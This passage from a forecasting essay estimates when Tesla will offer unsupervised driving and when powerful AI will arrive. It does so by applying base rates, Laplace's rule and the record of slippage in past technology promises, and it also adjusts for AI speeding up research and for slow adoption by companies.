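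The rule assumes that before the first trial, every possible success rate was equally likely. That implies a 50% chance in the first year, which was far too high for a driverless Tesla in 2016. Counting from 1987, when a car drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, gives 39 failures by the end of 2025 and a 2.4% chance. The rule also treats every year as alike, although the Teslas of 2026 are much better than those of 2016.

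The strongest reason to go above 8% is that Tesla now runs a driverless service. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting, says Tesla's safety report lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Human drivers would have had about 12 injury crashes over the 3.3 million miles Tesla reported in October, so zero is impressive if Tesla counted everything. But the routes are easy. Lambert writes that the cars keep to low-speed roads, largely avoid highways and stay out of the harder parts of town.

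Suppose a service like this is two to four times as likely to exist just before Tesla solves the general problem as in a year when the solution is still far off. Laplace's odds of 1 to 11 then rise to between 2 to 11 and 4 to 11, a probability of 15% to 27%. A higher multiplier would be hard to defend, because Waymo has run a public driverless service since October 2020 and still operates only in selected areas six years later.

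Musk's claim can mean several things, and each needs its own estimate.

| What happens by the end of 2027 | Chance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Some customers' cars drive unsupervised inside Tesla's taxi areas | 40% to 70% | This is closer to a product launch than to a new invention |
| Owners in at least one country can sleep through ordinary trips | 15% to 27% | Laplace's rule, raised for the running service |
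| The software can do this everywhere on Earth | 3% to 14% | If owners can sleep somewhere, there is a 20% to 50% chance that it works everywhere |

The estimate in the first row is the most uncertain. Elluswamy's date was about eight months away when he gave it, and the end of 2027 was 1.7 times as far away. Only one of the seven driverless promises had come true within 1.7 times the promised time, which suggests a 14% chance. But of the 17 other launches and milestones that Musk predicted by January 2022, according to Hudson Labs, 12 had happened by then, which suggests a 71% chance. Adding cars to a working fleet looks more like a launch, so the estimate is weighted towards the higher figure.

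The last row covers Musk's actual forecast. Its multipliers are rough, but nothing in his record supports the assumptions needed to reach 99%.

### Which past cases resemble AGI

For a driverless Tesla, the natural reference class is earlier promises of driverless cars. AGI has no obvious class, and the forecast depends heavily on which one is chosen. People who expect a long wait point to Watson and to cars, where impressive demonstrations came years before a useful product, if one came at all. Todd and others who expect a short wait point to the last two years, when AI leaders' predicted dates were only slightly too early. Flyvbjerg concedes that this problem makes his method hardest to use on new and unfamiliar technologies.

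Older technology forecasts offer some support for a light discount. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, and ten US Army scientists graded their accuracy. The average grade was 76%. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Kott and Perconti also cite a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the others. If AGI is like other information technologies, executives' dates for it may need a smaller discount than their dates for self-driving cars.

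Those marks are high partly because the grading was lenient. A technology counted as real if a tested system existed anywhere in the developed world, even if no army had adopted it. Some of the forecasts were also fairly safe, such as one that a mortar round would be precision guided. Open Philanthropy reviewed this study and similar ones and found little to learn from them, partly because nobody had compared the forecasters with a simple baseline.

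Another study that Kott and Perconti cite, by Fye and colleagues, used a much stricter test. It counted a forecast as right only if the event came within 30% of the stated horizon, which means a slippage ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. By that test, 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years were right, compared with only 14% of longer ones. A forecast also fails the test if the technology arrives much earlier than predicted, as AI's mathematical results did.

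The cases divide better by how easily people can check the result and how serious a mistake would be than by whether the technology is informational or physical, because Watson was pure software and still failed. This division separates mathematics and programming from cancer care and driving. By this standard, AGI belongs partly in both groups, since Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both proving theorems and working alone for weeks.

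It is fairest to do the calculation with each class. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI by April 2027, about 26 months away. The end of 2030 was 2.7 times as far away.

| If the date behaves like | By April 2027, on the record alone | By April 2027, given AI in late 2026 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent claims about AI | 50% | 17% | 80% |
| Promises of driverless cars | 11% | 2% | 36% |

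Two of the four firm claims in the recent class came true on time, OpenAI's about a research intern and Altman's about "novel insights", which gives 50% by Laplace's rule. Amodei's claim about code came true late for Anthropic, at a ratio of 1.8. Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human is still unmet at 1.3, so its status at 2.7 isn't yet known. The other three claims had all come true by 2.7, which gives 80% by the same rule. None of the seven driverless promises came true on time, which gives 11%, and the 36% is the Kaplan–Meier figure.

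The middle column adds the evidence that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in autumn 2026. The calculation assumes that this would be one-fifth as likely if powerful AI were about five months away as it would be if powerful AI were further off.

Weighting both classes equally gives powerful AI about a 10% chance of arriving by April 2027 and a 58% chance by the end of 2030. These estimates are based on 11 promises, so the range of 36% to 80% for 2030 is more useful than the midpoint. They also assume that powerful AI is no harder to deliver by its promised date than the earlier promises were by theirs. The LEAP experts, whose median date for a similar standard is 2050, clearly think it is harder, and anyone who trusts them should use lower probabilities.

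A forecaster has to decide separately how far to trust Anthropic's own date. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends pulling a forecast further towards the average of its class when such predictions are unreliable. If the class points to May 2030 and the company says April 2027, weighting the two dates equally gives about October 2028. Giving the company's date no weight leaves the forecast at May 2030.

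### Whether AI will speed up its own arrival

The most serious objection is that AI may now help build its successor, which neither Watson nor a self-driving car could do. If research speeds up as AI improves, the old ratios will overstate the delay. Flyvbjerg accepts that a method based on precedent may miss an unprecedented outcome.

The size of the effect depends on what limits the research. A ratio of 2.4 would put Anthropic's powerful AI in May 2030, about 41 months after December 2026. OpenAI's researchers estimated that their coding agents increased their output roughly 1.7-fold. If all the remaining work went 1.7 times as fast, it would take 24 months and end in December 2028. But if half of the time is spent waiting for chips to finish experiments, only the other half shrinks, and the work takes about 33 months, ending in the late summer of 2029. The date would be earlier if the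 agents kept improving and later if chips were in short supply.

Amodei already gives AI's help with its own development as a reason for his early dates. Someone who discounts his date and then shortens the wait because AI is accelerating research counts that effect twice. Shortening the wait makes more sense for a forecast that ignored the effect, such as a survey answer based on the pace of earlier years.

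Arguments of this kind have a poor record. Ray Kurzweil also reasoned that better technology would speed up the improvement of technology, and Luu found 7% of his predictions correct. Luu attributes the errors to Kurzweil looking at the shape of a curve without considering what produced it. Kurzweil extrapolated ever-faster gains in computer chips when, as Luu recalls, even undergraduate classes taught that the gains would soon slow.

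The present case has better evidence behind it, because people can measure what the agents do. Todd puts progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI accelerates its own research. Revenue is ahead of the scenario. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Higher revenue doesn't show that AI is accelerating its own research, though. A clearer sign would be a run of ambitious claims about AI research that came true well before their deadlines, with slippage ratios far below 1. So far OpenAI's intern has arrived about on time, which is a reason to take the acceleration seriously but not yet to disregard the older cases.

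### Adding time for deployment

Even if powerful AI arrives on schedule, companies may be slow to use it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Paul Hlivko, chief information officer of the insurer Wellmark, who expects change to be "longer, slower, and with far more friction than most expect". Wladawsky-Berger also quotes *The Economist*, which compared AI's unused potential to hundred-dollar bills on the street and asked why firms weren't picking them up.

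For this kind of delay, adding years to the promised date works better than multiplying the promised wait. Suppose a hospital takes two years to choose, test and install any new system. If an executive promises that AI will be running there in three months, it will be at least 21 months late and take at least eight times as long as promised, while a promise for ten years' time may not be late at all. A ratio taken from long promises would therefore badly understate the delay for a short one.

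The friction is real, but so far it has been weaker than forecasters expected. Todd's forecast that AI will assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, up from 5.7% at the end of 2025, may still prove right. If it does, two more doublings at one to two years each would bring the share to about half between 2029 and 2031. But growth usually slows as the easy cases run out, and assisting with a task is far less than taking it over.

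Powerful AI might spread faster than earlier software, because a system that can use a computer as an employee does would need less specialized equipment and fewer changes to a company's records. Someone would still have to give it access and take responsibility for its mistakes. A prediction that AI will replace a job therefore needs two adjustments: multiplying the predicted time until AI can do the work by a ratio, then adding some years for employers to hand the work over. The handover may add almost no time for programmers, but ten years have not been enough for radiologists, whose signature the law and insurers still require.
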